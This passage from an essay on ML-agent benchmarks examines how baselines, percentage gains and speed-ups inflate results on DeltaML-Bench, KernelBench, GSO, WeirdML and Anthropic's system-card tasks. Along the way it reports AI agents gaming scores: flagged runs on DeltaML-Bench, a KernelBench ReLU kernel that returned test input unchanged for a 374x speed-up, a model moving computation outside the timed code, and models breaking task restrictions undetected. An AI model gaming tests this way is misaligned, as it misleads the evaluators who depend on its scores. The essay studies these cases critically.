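Grosnit and colleagues also complain that MLAgentBench supplies scripts that guide the agent towards a solution. This applies mainly to the tasks with trained baselines, because the agent has to write more of the program itself on the four tasks with random baselines.

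## DeltaML-Bench: percentage gains over published results

One way to avoid a weak baseline is to use the score reported in a research paper, since its authors had good reason to make it strong. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) does this for 48 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a paper with its code, dataset and reported score, and has to beat that score. None of the baselines is random guessing. But a strong baseline can leave little room for improvement, so the percentage gain can be small.

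### How the tasks were chosen and scored

The tasks come from Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their code, data and results. Moukpe and colleagues looked for papers published after January 2024 with public code and a well-defined metric, which left about 380 candidates. Workers then had 15 to 20 minutes per repository to install the software, find the data and start training on a single graphics processor. They dropped a repository if it crashed or if training would take more than 24 hours. Of the 48 remaining tasks, 23 involve computer vision, and the rest cover tables, time series, graphs (including molecules) and text.

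The workers checked that training starts but did not have to finish it, so the check doesn't show that the code reaches the published score.

The benchmark scores each run by its relative gain as a percentage, with the published score as the baseline *b*. A result that fails to beat the baseline scores zero, however bad it is. Any positive gain counts as a success, whereas the threshold in MLAgentBench is ten per cent.

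### Results by model, scaffold and time

Moukpe and colleagues tested two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each with two scaffolds. The first, Modular, is adapted from an agent by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The second, ARG, is the researchers' own and keeps a tree of candidate solutions, developing the promising ones and backtracking from the others. Each combination of model and scaffold had four runs per task with a six-hour limit and two more with a 12-hour limit.

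| Model and scaffold | Success rate, 4 × 6 hours | Success rate, 2 × 12 hours | Average gain, 4 × 6 hours | Average gain, 2 × 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

Under a six-hour limit, switching to the ARG scaffold raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4% to 33.9%. Under a 12-hour limit, its success rate with ARG was 49.0%. It isn't clear that the extra time caused this increase, because GPT-5's ARG runs averaged only 2.4 hours under the shorter limit and 3.4 hours under the longer one. Claude's success rate fell under the longer limit with both scaffolds.

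An audit flagged up to 47.9% of runs in some Modular configurations for gaming the score, but none of the ARG runs. Flags were 2.1 times as common on tasks with a baseline accuracy above 95%, where it is hardest to improve the score without gaming it. Moukpe and colleagues do not claim that strong baselines cause gaming.

### Why the success rate rose and the average gain did not

Between the two time limits, the success rate of GPT-5 with ARG rose by 15 points while its average gain stayed near 10%. Failed runs count as zero, so the average gain is the success rate multiplied by the average gain of the successful runs. The average gain of the successful runs must therefore have fallen from about 30% to about 21%.

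Many of the new successes were small gains. On five tasks, the success rate rose from 25% or less to 100%, yet the average gain under the longer limit was below 5% on each. A task that goes from no gain to a 4% gain adds only 0.08 percentage points to an average over 48 tasks.

Meanwhile, a few very large gains disappeared. On SumMe, a video summarisation task, one of the four six-hour runs succeeded and the average gain was 73.2%, so that single run must have gained about 293%. Neither of the 12-hour runs succeeded. This one task lowered the overall average by 1.5 points, enough to cancel 18 new gains of 4%. (An error can't fall by more than 100%, so higher must be better on this task's metric. If the metric's maximum is 1, the published baseline was at most 0.25. Even a published score can be low enough to produce the inflated percentages that come with weak starter code.)

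Moukpe and colleagues warn that a few tasks account for most of the total gain. Across the eight configurations, the five best tasks supply between 58.0% and 97.8% of it, and in six configurations the median task has a gain of zero. The success rate, by contrast, ignores the size of each gain, so 0.3% and 293% count equally. The two figures for GPT-5 could mean that the agent became more reliable at small improvements but had less luck with big ones.

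### The ceiling on a percentage gain

If a metric has a maximum of 1 and higher is better, the largest possible relative gain is (1 − *b*) / *b*. The table applies this limit and the 100% limit for errors to some of the tasks. The last column gives the highest average gain that any of the eight configurations achieved.

| Task | Metric | Published baseline | Largest possible gain | Highest average gain |
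|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTox (toxicity of drugs) | AUC | 0.97 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| WiGesture (gestures from wireless signals) | Accuracy | 93.94% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Stanford Cars (photographs of cars) | Accuracy | 76.72% | 30.3% | 11.9% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | ROUGE-L | 27.4 out of 100 | 265% | 109.9% |
| California Housing (generated tables) | Mean squared error | 0.39 | 100% | 37.1% |
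| ZINC (properties of molecules) | Mean absolute error | 0.065 | 100% | 0% |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of a human-written summary.

The largest possible percentage gain falls below 10% once the baseline accuracy passes 90.9% (1 / 1.1). A rule requiring a 10% gain would therefore fail even a perfect gesture recogniser on WiGesture. DeltaML-Bench avoids this by counting any gain as a success, but the ceiling still distorts its average gain. On ClinTox, GPT-5 with ARG averaged a gain of 3.0% under the longer limit, which means an AUC above 0.999. This near-perfect result counts for less than a thirtieth of the agent's average gain on the news summaries, where its scores were still far from the maximum.

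A high ceiling doesn't make a task easy, either. ZINC's error could in theory fall by 100%, yet no configuration improved it at all. *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2025) compares neural networks for graphs, which are data made of points and links, such as atoms and their bonds. It lists a 2024 model with an error of 0.057 on ZINC, which would be a gain of 12% over the benchmark's baseline. A possible gain of about that size seems more realistic than 100%.

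### Accuracy or error: the same result, two gains

Suppose an agent raises the accuracy on WiGesture from 93.94% to 96.97%. This is a relative gain of 3.2%, below the 10% needed to pass. If the paper had reported the error rate instead, the same predictions would lower it from 6.06% to 3.03%, a gain of 50%, and the run would pass.

If the baseline accuracy is *b*, raising it by *d* is a relative gain of *d* / *b* in accuracy and a relative reduction of *d* / (1 − *b*) in error. The error figure is *b* / (1 − *b*) times the accuracy figure, a ratio of 15.5 for WiGesture and 3.3 for Stanford Cars. The two figures are equal at a baseline of 50%, and below that the accuracy figure is larger.

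The choice can also reverse a comparison between tasks. The averages and success rates that Moukpe and colleagues report imply that one ARG run reached about 99.0% accuracy on WiGesture and another reached about 95.0% on Stanford Cars.

| Run | Accuracy before and after | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiGesture | 93.94% to 99.0% | 5.4% | 84% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.72% to 95.0% | 23.8% | 79% |

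By accuracy, the Stanford Cars run did more than four times as well. By error, the WiGesture run was slightly ahead.

Research by humans shows the same pattern. Luo and colleagues improved an older graph network by adding standard techniques. On a graph version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 67.31% to 77.22%, a relative gain of 14.7%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it rose from 97.34% to 98.71%, a relative gain of only 1.4%. Yet the MNIST improvement removed a larger share of the remaining errors, 52% compared with 30% on CIFAR-10.

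Reporting every classification task by its error rate could still make small differences look large. Going from 99.0% to 99.5% accuracy halves the error rate, but on a test set of 1,000 items the difference is five answers, which could easily be due to chance.

Success in DeltaML-Bench does not depend on whether the metric is written as accuracy or error. A rise in accuracy is also a fall in error, so the gain is positive either way. This is an advantage of a zero threshold, but it also means that very small gains count as successes.

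### Gains smaller than the noise

Retraining the same network with a different random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training data, changes its score. Luo and colleagues trained each model with five seeds. On ogbg-molhiv, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, their improved network averaged an AUC of 0.8040 with a standard deviation of 0.0164, or 2.0% of the average.

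DeltaML-Bench has a task with the same dataset and network, and probably uses this figure as its baseline. Both 12-hour runs of GPT-5 with ARG count as successes on this task, with an average gain of 0.33%, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve around the average, an agent that only retrained the unchanged network would gain more than 0.33% in over 40% of attempts.

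Repeated attempts make this worse. With five unchanged networks, there is a 97% chance that at least one would beat the average, and the best would beat it by about 2.4% on average. An agent that could see each network's test score would only have to submit the best one.

A fixed margin would not solve the problem, because noise varies too much between tasks. On MNIST, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.14% of the average accuracy, so a gain of 0.8% is almost six standard deviations and very unlikely to be luck. On ogbg-molhiv, the same percentage gain is almost no evidence of improvement. A sensible threshold would depend on each task's spread across seeds, which many papers do not report and which takes a lot of compute to measure.

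Scores can also swing within a single training run. Moukpe and colleagues print the log of a nine-minute ClinTox run that passed their audit. The log gives the AUC at six points, three above the published 0.97 and three below. The best was 0.9947, after five passes through the data, and the last was 0.9417, after 30. Keeping the best version of the model is normal practice, but it inflates the score if the agent picks it using the same data used for the final score.

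### Published numbers and the agent's own setup

The published score and the agent's score come from different computers and software, and sometimes from different procedures. These differences may account for part of any gain or failure.

For example, a standard forecasting test is to predict the next 336 hours of ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from electricity transformers. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Decomposition Framework for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports a mean absolute error of 0.436 for PatchTST, an existing model. *SOFTS* (2024) reports 0.462 for the same model on the same test. The lower figure is a 5.6% gain over the higher one, with no new model. One likely reason for the difference is that the *SOFTS* experiments always fed the model 96 hours of past data, while the other paper's experiments tried inputs of up to 720 hours and kept the best.

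DeltaML-Bench has a task based on each of these two papers. The baseline for the first is an error of 0.427, and the paper reports errors of 0.429 to 0.469 for nine rival methods. GPT-5 with ARG averaged a gain of 40.5% across two 12-hour runs, which implies an error of about 0.25. On the *SOFTS* task, where the paper's error is 0.452, the same agent gained only 1.8%. An error of about 0.25 on this task would have been a gain of about 44%.

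An agent that had found a forecasting method so far ahead of the field should have done well on both tasks. More likely, the two sets of runs did not measure the same thing. The benchmark's scoring script runs an evaluation function from the agent's submission, so an agent that rescales the data or tests on a different stretch of it can, without cheating, get an error that isn't comparable with the paper's.

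At least one recorded gain appears to be impossible. Luo and colleagues' MNIST network, which matches another of the tasks, has an accuracy of 98.712%, so nobody can improve on it by more than 1.3%. Most of the recorded averages for that task fit this limit, but for GPT-5 with ARG under the longer limit the figure is 30.7%. Cutting it to 1.3% would lower that configuration's overall average from 10.1% to 9.5%. (The benchmark's tables also disagree with each other in places. For Claude with Modular on California Housing, they list an average gain of 34.6% next to a success rate of 0%.)

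A published number can also be too hard to match. When Luo and colleagues retrained competing models in their own setup, the results did not surpass those in the original papers, so they reported the papers' figures instead. An agent whose reproduction falls short of the published number has to make up the difference before it scores anything, and the floor at zero hides that progress. The benchmark also admits repositories that need up to 24 hours of training but gives the agent at most 12, so a score of zero may only mean that the original training did not fit in the time limit.

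The obvious remedy is to rerun the paper's code with the agent's hardware, time budget and evaluator, so that only the source code differs, as Chi and colleagues did for AI4AI-Bench. This requires a full training run per task, or several if the benchmark makers want to measure the noise. A faulty installation can also weaken the baseline, and the agent then gets credit for repairing it. A published number requires no new runs, and a mistake by the benchmark makers can't weaken it. It is also the number a human researcher would have to beat to publish.

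A rerun is hard to avoid when the results are running times. *AIM* (2026), a study of agents that manage research ideas, reran both the baseline and the reference solution of each system-optimisation task on the same machine as the agents' programs.

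## Speed-ups over slow starter code

In some tasks, the agent receives a program that already gives the right answer and has to make it run faster. The usual score is the speed-up, which is the old running time divided by the new one. A program that goes from 100 seconds to 50 has a speed-up of 2×. On MLAgentBench's two running-time tasks, the ten per cent rule amounts to a speed-up of just 1.11×.

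Running time has no chance level, but naive starter code inflates gains much as a random baseline does. If the starter code uses none of the many standard remedies for slow code, such as running on all of the processor's cores, the first few edits produce a very large speed-up. Benchmark makers can also make the starter code as slow as they like, whereas chance accuracy is fixed for a given test.

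### One result on three scales

Suppose that the starter code takes 100 seconds, an expert's version takes 5 and the agent's takes 50.

| Scale | Agent | Expert | Agent's gain as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2× | 20× | 5% (1 / 19, counting from 1×) |
| Seconds saved | 50 | 95 | 53% |
| Halvings of the running time | 1 | 4.3 | 23% |

The agent looks best in seconds saved, because the first halving saves 50 seconds and all later improvements together can save only another 50. It looks worst on the speed-up scale, where each further halving adds more than the last. The third row is a logarithmic scale:

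share of the expert's gain = log(100 / 50) / log(100 / 5) = 0.23

The logarithm suits this kind of work because optimisations tend to multiply. Say the expert made one change that doubled the speed and another that raised it tenfold. The doubling saves 50 seconds if it comes first, but only 5 if it comes second. On the logarithmic scale, it counts as one halving in either order. (This assumes that each change speeds up the whole program. A change to one part helps less if that part takes up little of the time.)

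A logarithmic scale does not correct for slow starter code, though. Suppose the benchmark makers add a useless loop, so that the starter code takes 1,000 seconds, and the agent deletes the loop but otherwise only gets back to its earlier time of 50 seconds. Its speed-up is now 20× instead of 2×, and its share of the expert's gain rises from 23% to 57% on the logarithmic scale and from 53% to 95% in seconds. Only the comparison between the two finished programs stays the same, with the agent's taking ten times as long as the expert's.

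A hiring test that Anthropic has made public shows the same effect with real numbers. Applicants optimise a program for a simulated processor, and the score is the number of clock cycles it needs. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the public version starts at 147,734 cycles, while an earlier two-hour version started at 18,532. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles on the two-hour version, which matches the best human result in two hours. The documentation lists this as a speed-up of 82.5×, calculated from the public version's starter code, but the speed-up is 10.4× over the code the model started with. Even on a logarithmic scale, almost half of the listed gain was already in that code.

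### KernelBench and the speed of PyTorch

*KernelBench* (2025) uses a much faster baseline. Each of its 250 problems is a piece of a neural network written in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. The language model has to write a replacement in the form of a GPU kernel, a low-level program that runs the computation on a graphics processor. The evaluator feeds random inputs to both versions, checks that the outputs match, and times them. The benchmark's measure is

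fast_p = share of problems whose kernel is correct and has a speed-up greater than *p*

With *p* = 1, this is the share of problems on which the model's kernel is faster than PyTorch, and with *p* = 2, the share on which it is more than twice as fast. Incorrect kernels count as failures, so a model can't raise its score by solving only the easy problems. Values of *p* below 1 are also informative, because PyTorch relies on kernels optimised by specialists, and reaching even a fraction of their speed is an achievement.

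But PyTorch's speed depends on its settings. One setting, TF32, can be turned on with a single line of code and lets PyTorch multiply matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers on special circuits in recent Nvidia processors, at slightly lower precision. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves TF32 off. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, estimate that turning it on makes the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems. A kernel that merely calls Nvidia's own matrix library with TF32 on therefore appears to be a large improvement over the slower baseline.

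They tested seven language models in May 2026, keeping the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. Under the standard rules, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up of 1.43×. With TF32 on and stricter correctness tests, this fell to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the fall came from each change. They used 97 problems that chain several operations together. On these, the faster baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. On the 100 single-operation problems, the stricter tests had more effect, cutting the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.

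One kernel shows why the tests matter. ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, and GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned it untouched, for a speed-up of 374×. Zhang and colleagues caught such tricks by also running each kernel on inputs that they had enlarged, shrunk or negated. (They report geometric means, which limit the damage. If one kernel in a hundred goes from 1× to 374×, the geometric mean rises by 6%, but the ordinary average rises from 1× to 4.7×.)

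A model can win on a larger share of problems but have a lower average speed-up. With the faster baseline and stricter tests, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 64.9% of the chained problems but averaged only 0.85×, because the kernels that lost did so by a wider margin than the others won. On the 50 whole-network problems, it beat PyTorch only 32.0% of the time but averaged 0.92×.

The TF32 baseline is more realistic, but it puts kernels that keep the original code's full precision at a disadvantage, because it compares them with a version of PyTorch that uses lower precision. The results also come from single answers by models that could not time and revise their kernels, so agents would probably do better, and stronger models have appeared since.

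Other benchmarks use even faster reference points. *FastKernels* (2026) compares kernels with those already used in leading software for running language models. Its related-work section describes another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, which has no software baseline and scores programs against the fastest time the hardware could theoretically allow, so bad starter code can't inflate the scores.

### GSO: an expert's change as the target

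KernelBench supplies no optimised solutions for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether a 1.2× speed-up on a given problem is excellent or poor. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark for software-optimisation agents, takes its tasks from real codebases where a human expert had already made the code faster. The agent gets the code from before that change, along with tests of running time and correctness, and has to write a patch that aims to match the expert's speed.

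In the worked example, an agent that cut the runtime from 100 seconds to 50 would double the starter code's speed, but its code would still take ten times as long as the 5-second target. The starter code comes from a real project, so nobody slowed it down for the test.

However, the target is only as demanding as the expert's work. A programmer who fixes only one bottleneck may leave easier gains behind, and then an agent can pass without matching what that programmer could have done in a week. If the project is public, the expert's change may also be in the model's training data.

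### Speed-up thresholds in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used speed-ups over starter code to judge whether its models could automate AI research. The system cards it publishes with new models include two such tasks. The model optimises a kernel in one and speeds up a program that trains a small language model using only a CPU in the other.

Anthropic translated the speed-ups into hours of human work. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, it estimated that a 4× speed-up on the kernel task represents about one hour and 200× about eight hours. The threshold for that task was 100×. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that 300× represents about 40 hours. On the training task, the threshold was 4×, the same speed-up as an expert's reference solution. Anthropic took that speed-up to represent four to eight hours.

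| Model | Kernel task, best speed-up | Training task, average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× (427× with an experimental scaffold) | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× | 50.7× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× | 69.6× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 449× | 68.5× |

All the training figures except the last come from June 2026, when Anthropic reran the task after finding a bug. Earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, and the speed-up depended on the type. On a fixed processor, Opus 4.7's score rose from 34.8× to 50.7×, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed. Timing both programs on the same machine removes the effect of hardware only if a better processor speeds up both by the same factor, and an optimised program may well use processor features that the slow one does not.

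In the rerun, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) also just missed the threshold, with a speed-up of 3.95×. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed it with 6.55×. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.6×, well below its predecessor, because it typically stopped after one round of further optimisation.

These tests were meant to rule out abilities needed to speed up AI research substantially. If a model failed, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked those abilities, but a pass did not show that it had them. An easy baseline is a cautious choice for this purpose, because models pass too early and the company then has to look for other evidence.

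That is roughly what happened. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 had about reached its thresholds but could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It argued that the tasks were short pieces of such a job, and relied on a survey in which none of 18 employees thought the model could fully automate the role. For Opus 4.6, it called most of the automated tests saturated and based its decision mainly on another survey. Five of the 16 participants at first said that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months or already did. After contacting them to clarify their views, Anthropic counted none of them as holding that view.

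When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it no longer regarded the tasks as evidence that a model was below the danger level. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below that level mainly because staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company conceded that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to outsiders. It still reported the scores for comparison in the cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, with the same conclusion.

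Anthropic did not run these tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, so the model's *System Card* (September 2026) has no results for them. One of the tests it reports instead is CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. The answers are compared with the causes the engineers found, so no starter program affects the score. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

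### Do human hours repair the weak baseline?

Converting speed-ups into estimated hours of human work partly solves the problem of slow starter code. The estimate depends on how hard it is to reach a given speed, so a useless loop in the starter code would multiply every speed-up but add only minutes to the estimate. Using hours also distinguishes between equal speed-ups that take different amounts of work. A 4× speed-up represents about one hour on the kernel task and four to eight hours on the training task.

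On the kernel task, the last step, from a 200× to a 300× speed-up, accounts for 32 of the 40 estimated hours, but on the logarithmic scale it is only 0.6 of the 8.2 halvings in run time.

| Speed-up on the kernel task | Halvings of the running time | Estimated human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0 | 1 |
| 200× | 7.6 | 8 |
| 300× | 8.2 | 40 |

The same steepness makes the hours very sensitive to small differences. Opus 4.6 scored 190× with the standard scaffold and 427× with the experimental one, so the same model's result was equivalent to either just under eight hours of human work or well over forty. The results table also gives each model's best kernel run, and Anthropic ran 30 trials of every test for Opus 4.6. The best of 30 attempts is not directly comparable with an estimate of what one person achieves in one attempt.

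Speed-ups above the highest human reference point can't be converted into hours of human work. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* compares Mythos Preview's speed-up of about 52× on the training task with the four to eight hours a skilled person would need to reach 4×, and calls the model superhuman at this kind of work. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show how long a person would take to reach 52×. If each day of work cut the running time to a quarter, as the first did, an expert would reach 16× after two days and 64× after three, but if progress stalled, the expert might never reach 52×.

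The models' lead over the expert also depends on the scale. Mythos 5's program, with a speed-up of 69.6×, is about 17 times as fast as the expert's. Its gain over the starter code is three times the expert's when measured in halvings of the run time, but only 1.3 times when measured in seconds saved.

The hours also have to be estimated again whenever the starter code changes. With Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a harder version of the training task, which starts from already optimised code. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were almost level on the easier version but scored 8.4× and 14.2× on the harder one, so the stronger baseline separated models that the weaker one could not. But the results table equates a speed-up of more than 4× with four to eight hours for both versions. A fourfold gain should normally take longer over optimised code than over naive code, so at least one of these estimates is doubtful.

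An estimate of human hours also assumes that the model did the same work as the human. In some runs of the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than looking up the answer. Anthropic excluded these runs. It had earlier dropped two versions of the kernel task that prohibited certain optimisations, because recent models often broke the restrictions and the grader didn't detect this.

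An agent on a speed-up task can run its program at any moment and see whether the last change helped, so the tests do not support applying the hours literally to research in general. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless treats the 40-hour marks as evidence that Mythos Preview can complete research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, found that such models are especially strong where feedback is plentiful and success is easy to measure. It suspects that feedback in much of real AI research is sparser and more expensive. It also rated the model as still below expert level in research judgement.

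## House Prices and other tests against simple models

A simple model's score is a more useful reference point than the score of random predictions, because nobody who needed to predict house prices would use random numbers. A simple model's score is usually easy to obtain, and comparing an agent's score with it shows whether the agent has improved on what was already available.

### House Prices on one scale

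House Prices is a Kaggle competition for beginners in which entrants predict the sale prices of houses from a table of their features. It corresponds to the house-price task in MLAgentBench, one of the four tasks with a random baseline.

In one early experiment, a former data scientist used ChatGPT's ordinary chat window to enter the competition, running its scripts by hand and pasting the output back. The first script crashed twice before ChatGPT got it to work. The working script filled each gap in the table with the column's median or most common value, turned categories into numbers, and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used 100 trees and no tuning. The predictions reached the 55th percentile of 4,480 entrants.

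When asked to refine the script, ChatGPT switched to gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It also added a search over the model's settings. This entry came 1,298th, ahead of 71% of entrants. A third attempt did worse.

The ranks do not measure the size of the errors, so the table below uses illustrative figures, with the forest explaining 85% of the variance in prices and the boosted model 90%. Errors are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the price, which ChatGPT's script also predicted, and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. The rows for random and constant predictions follow from the earlier arithmetic, with random guesses drawn from the distribution of true prices.

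| Prediction or pass mark | Error | Gain over random | Gain over constant | Kaggle percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.41σ | 0% | −41% | |
| *10% better than random* | 1.27σ | 10% | −27% | |
| Constant prediction | 1.00σ | 29% | 0% | |
| *10% better than the constant* | 0.90σ | 36% | 10% | |
| Random forest (assumed error) | 0.39σ | 73% | 61% | 55th |
| *10% better than the forest* | 0.35σ | 75% | 65% | |
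| Boosted model (assumed error) | 0.32σ | 78% | 68% | 71st |

To pass against the random baseline, an agent needs about 14% of the improvement that the untuned forest achieves. Using the constant as the baseline stops programs that ignore the houses' features from passing, but the pass mark is still far below the standard of any model a data scientist would submit. With the forest as the baseline, ChatGPT's first working script no longer passes, but its second does, with a gain of 18%.

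The gains over random prediction also hide the difference between the two models. The gains are 73% and 78%, yet about 700 entrants finished between the two models. Random prediction is such a weak baseline that any sensible model achieves most of the percentage gain.

The percentiles are also flawed because Kaggle entries range from serious attempts to test runs, and many do not beat a simple baseline. But the forest's score does not depend on who entered, and anyone can reproduce it in a few minutes.

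### WeirdML: starter code at chance, with no pass mark

A weak starting program does no harm if the score is not calculated from it. In *How good are LLMs at doing ML on an unknown dataset?*, Håvard Tveit Ihle, who later created the benchmark WeirdML, tested the chatbots GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced. Each item in his dataset was a set of 512 points on a plane. Some of the points traced a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest were noise. The chatbots had 1,000 labelled examples and five chances to submit a program that would recognise the shapes.

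The prompt included an example script with a small neural network, which had a test loss of about 1.6. Ihle told the chatbots that this loss corresponded to random chance and that the script was mostly there to show them how to load the data. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right shape, so a model that gives each of the five shapes a probability of 0.2 has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61.

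If Ihle had used the ten per cent rule, the pass mark would have been a loss of about 1.45. A model could reach it by giving the right shape a probability of 23.5% every time instead of 20%. No chatbot beat chance, though Claude came closest. It proposed turning the points into a picture and applying an image network, but its final program had bugs. Ihle developed the idea himself and reached about 70% accuracy.

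For an easier version, Ihle fixed the size, position and rotation of the shapes. The example script now scored 31%, so a pass mark set at a 10% gain over it would be 34%. GPT-4o's first program reached 58% and its third 78%, although Ihle considered its network a poor choice because it relied on patterns in the order of the points, which was random. When he sorted the points from left to right and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to about 90%. Claude's first program reached about 95%, but Ihle disqualified it for using the test set to choose the best version of the model.

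The prompt for the easier version gave chance level as 25%, but with five equally common shapes it would be 20%. The mistake did not affect any result. An accuracy of 78% is the same whether the example script scores 20% or 31%, while the relative gain would be 290% in one case and 152% in the other. (A better example script could still help a chatbot write a better program. It just couldn't change the score of a given program.)

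*WeirdML*, now in its second version, has 17 tasks and keeps this absolute scoring. In each run, a language model submits up to five programs and receives the test accuracy and the program's output after each of the first four. Each program can run for up to two minutes on one graphics processor. A run's score is its best test accuracy, and the final score averages these over the runs for each task, normally five, and then over tasks. Ihle has described only six of the tasks publicly, so the others are unlikely to be in models' training data.

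In a variant called *Agentic WeirdML*, the model can also explore the training data and test its own programs before submitting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% in this variant and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, compared with 84.9% and 76.4% in the standard test. The agents seldom beat the best score any model had recorded on a task, but came close to it much more consistently. In some runs they got around the two-minute limit by training a network beforehand and pasting its weights into the submitted program as text. Ihle let these results stand because the rules allowed the workaround and its effect on the scores was unclear.

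Absolute scores avoid the problem of a weak baseline, but they don't show how good a result such as 88% is. Trivial guessing can achieve part of any average accuracy, and how much it achieves differs between tasks. For example, one task is to predict whether a chess game ended in a win for white, a win for black or a draw. Always answering "white" is right about half the time, so Ihle draws the chance line at 50%.

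Where random guessing would score above zero, Epoch AI, a research group that includes WeirdML in its collection of benchmarks, rescales the results so that guessing scores zero, much as US AISI did with starter code. If a perfect score stays at 100%, an accuracy of 80% becomes 75% on the five shapes and 60% on the chess games. The top of the scale is still a perfect score, which may be impossible. Ihle thinks it is very hard to exceed 80% on the chess task. He therefore also averages the best score that any model has achieved on each task, which gives 92.3% and suggests that the two agents had little room left to improve.

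WeirdML has no human results for comparison. In a discussion below *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, Ihle explains that his own attempt would be unfair because he has seen what worked for the models. For *WeirdML Time Horizons*, he asked language models to estimate how long a typical human researcher would need to reach various scores. By these estimates, the length of tasks the best models could handle rose from about 24 minutes in June 2023 to about 38 hours in February 2026. He advises treating the results with great caution. Running a standard method on all 17 tasks would provide a firmer reference point and cost much less than hiring people.

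### Automated tools as a ready-made bar

For data in tables, benchmark makers can use automated machine-learning (AutoML) tools instead of building the simple model themselves. These tools take a table and a time limit, try many models and settings, and return a trained model. They did this before language models could write working code. If an agent cannot beat such a tool on a task, its cost on that task is not yet justified.

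Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, compared nine of these tools on 71 classification tasks and 33 tasks of predicting a quantity. Each tool had either one hour or four hours on an ordinary eight-core machine. The benchmark also includes three baselines of increasing strength:

- a constant predictor, which always gives the average value or the overall frequencies of the classes
- a random forest with up to 2,000 trees
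- a tuned random forest, which first tries up to 11 values of the setting that matters most and keeps the best

The researchers meant the tuned forest to resemble a person's typical first attempt, and it proved hard to beat. The tool TPOT ranked no better than the baselines, and only AutoGluon and LightAutoML had significantly better average ranks in every setting. Four hours of computing gave only slightly better results than one hour.

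To compare tasks with different metrics, Gijsbers and colleagues rescaled each result so that the untuned forest scores 0 and the best result from any tool scores 1. A negative score means the tool did worse than the forest. The top of this scale is known to be reachable, unlike a perfect score. But the top moves whenever a better tool enters, and the scale exaggerates small differences on tasks where even the best tool barely improves on the forest.

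If a tool crashes or runs out of time, the researchers give it the constant predictor's score for that part of the task. Leaving out the failures would reward unreliable tools, because crashes are more common on difficult datasets. Using the forest's score would give those tools unearned credit for a model that can take a long time to train. With the illustrative House Prices errors, and the boosted model as the best result, a crash would score about −8.6 on a scale where the best tool scores 1. An ordinary average would then depend mostly on crashes, so it makes sense to present ranks and box plots, as the researchers do.

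A benchmark for agents could instead score the constant as 0 and the tuned forest as 1. If tuning left the forest's error on House Prices unchanged, the boosted model would score 1.12 and the pass mark set relative to random prediction would be −0.45. Readers could then tell, without knowing the metric, that an agent scoring above 1 had done better than a routine first attempt.

### How weak comparisons inflate claims

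Researchers made the same mistake long before they tested agents, and in one field there is a careful count of how often. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed work on partial differential equations from fluid mechanics and related fields, such as those that describe the flow of air over a wing. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster.

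McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard one. 76 of these articles claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim checked each claim against two rules.

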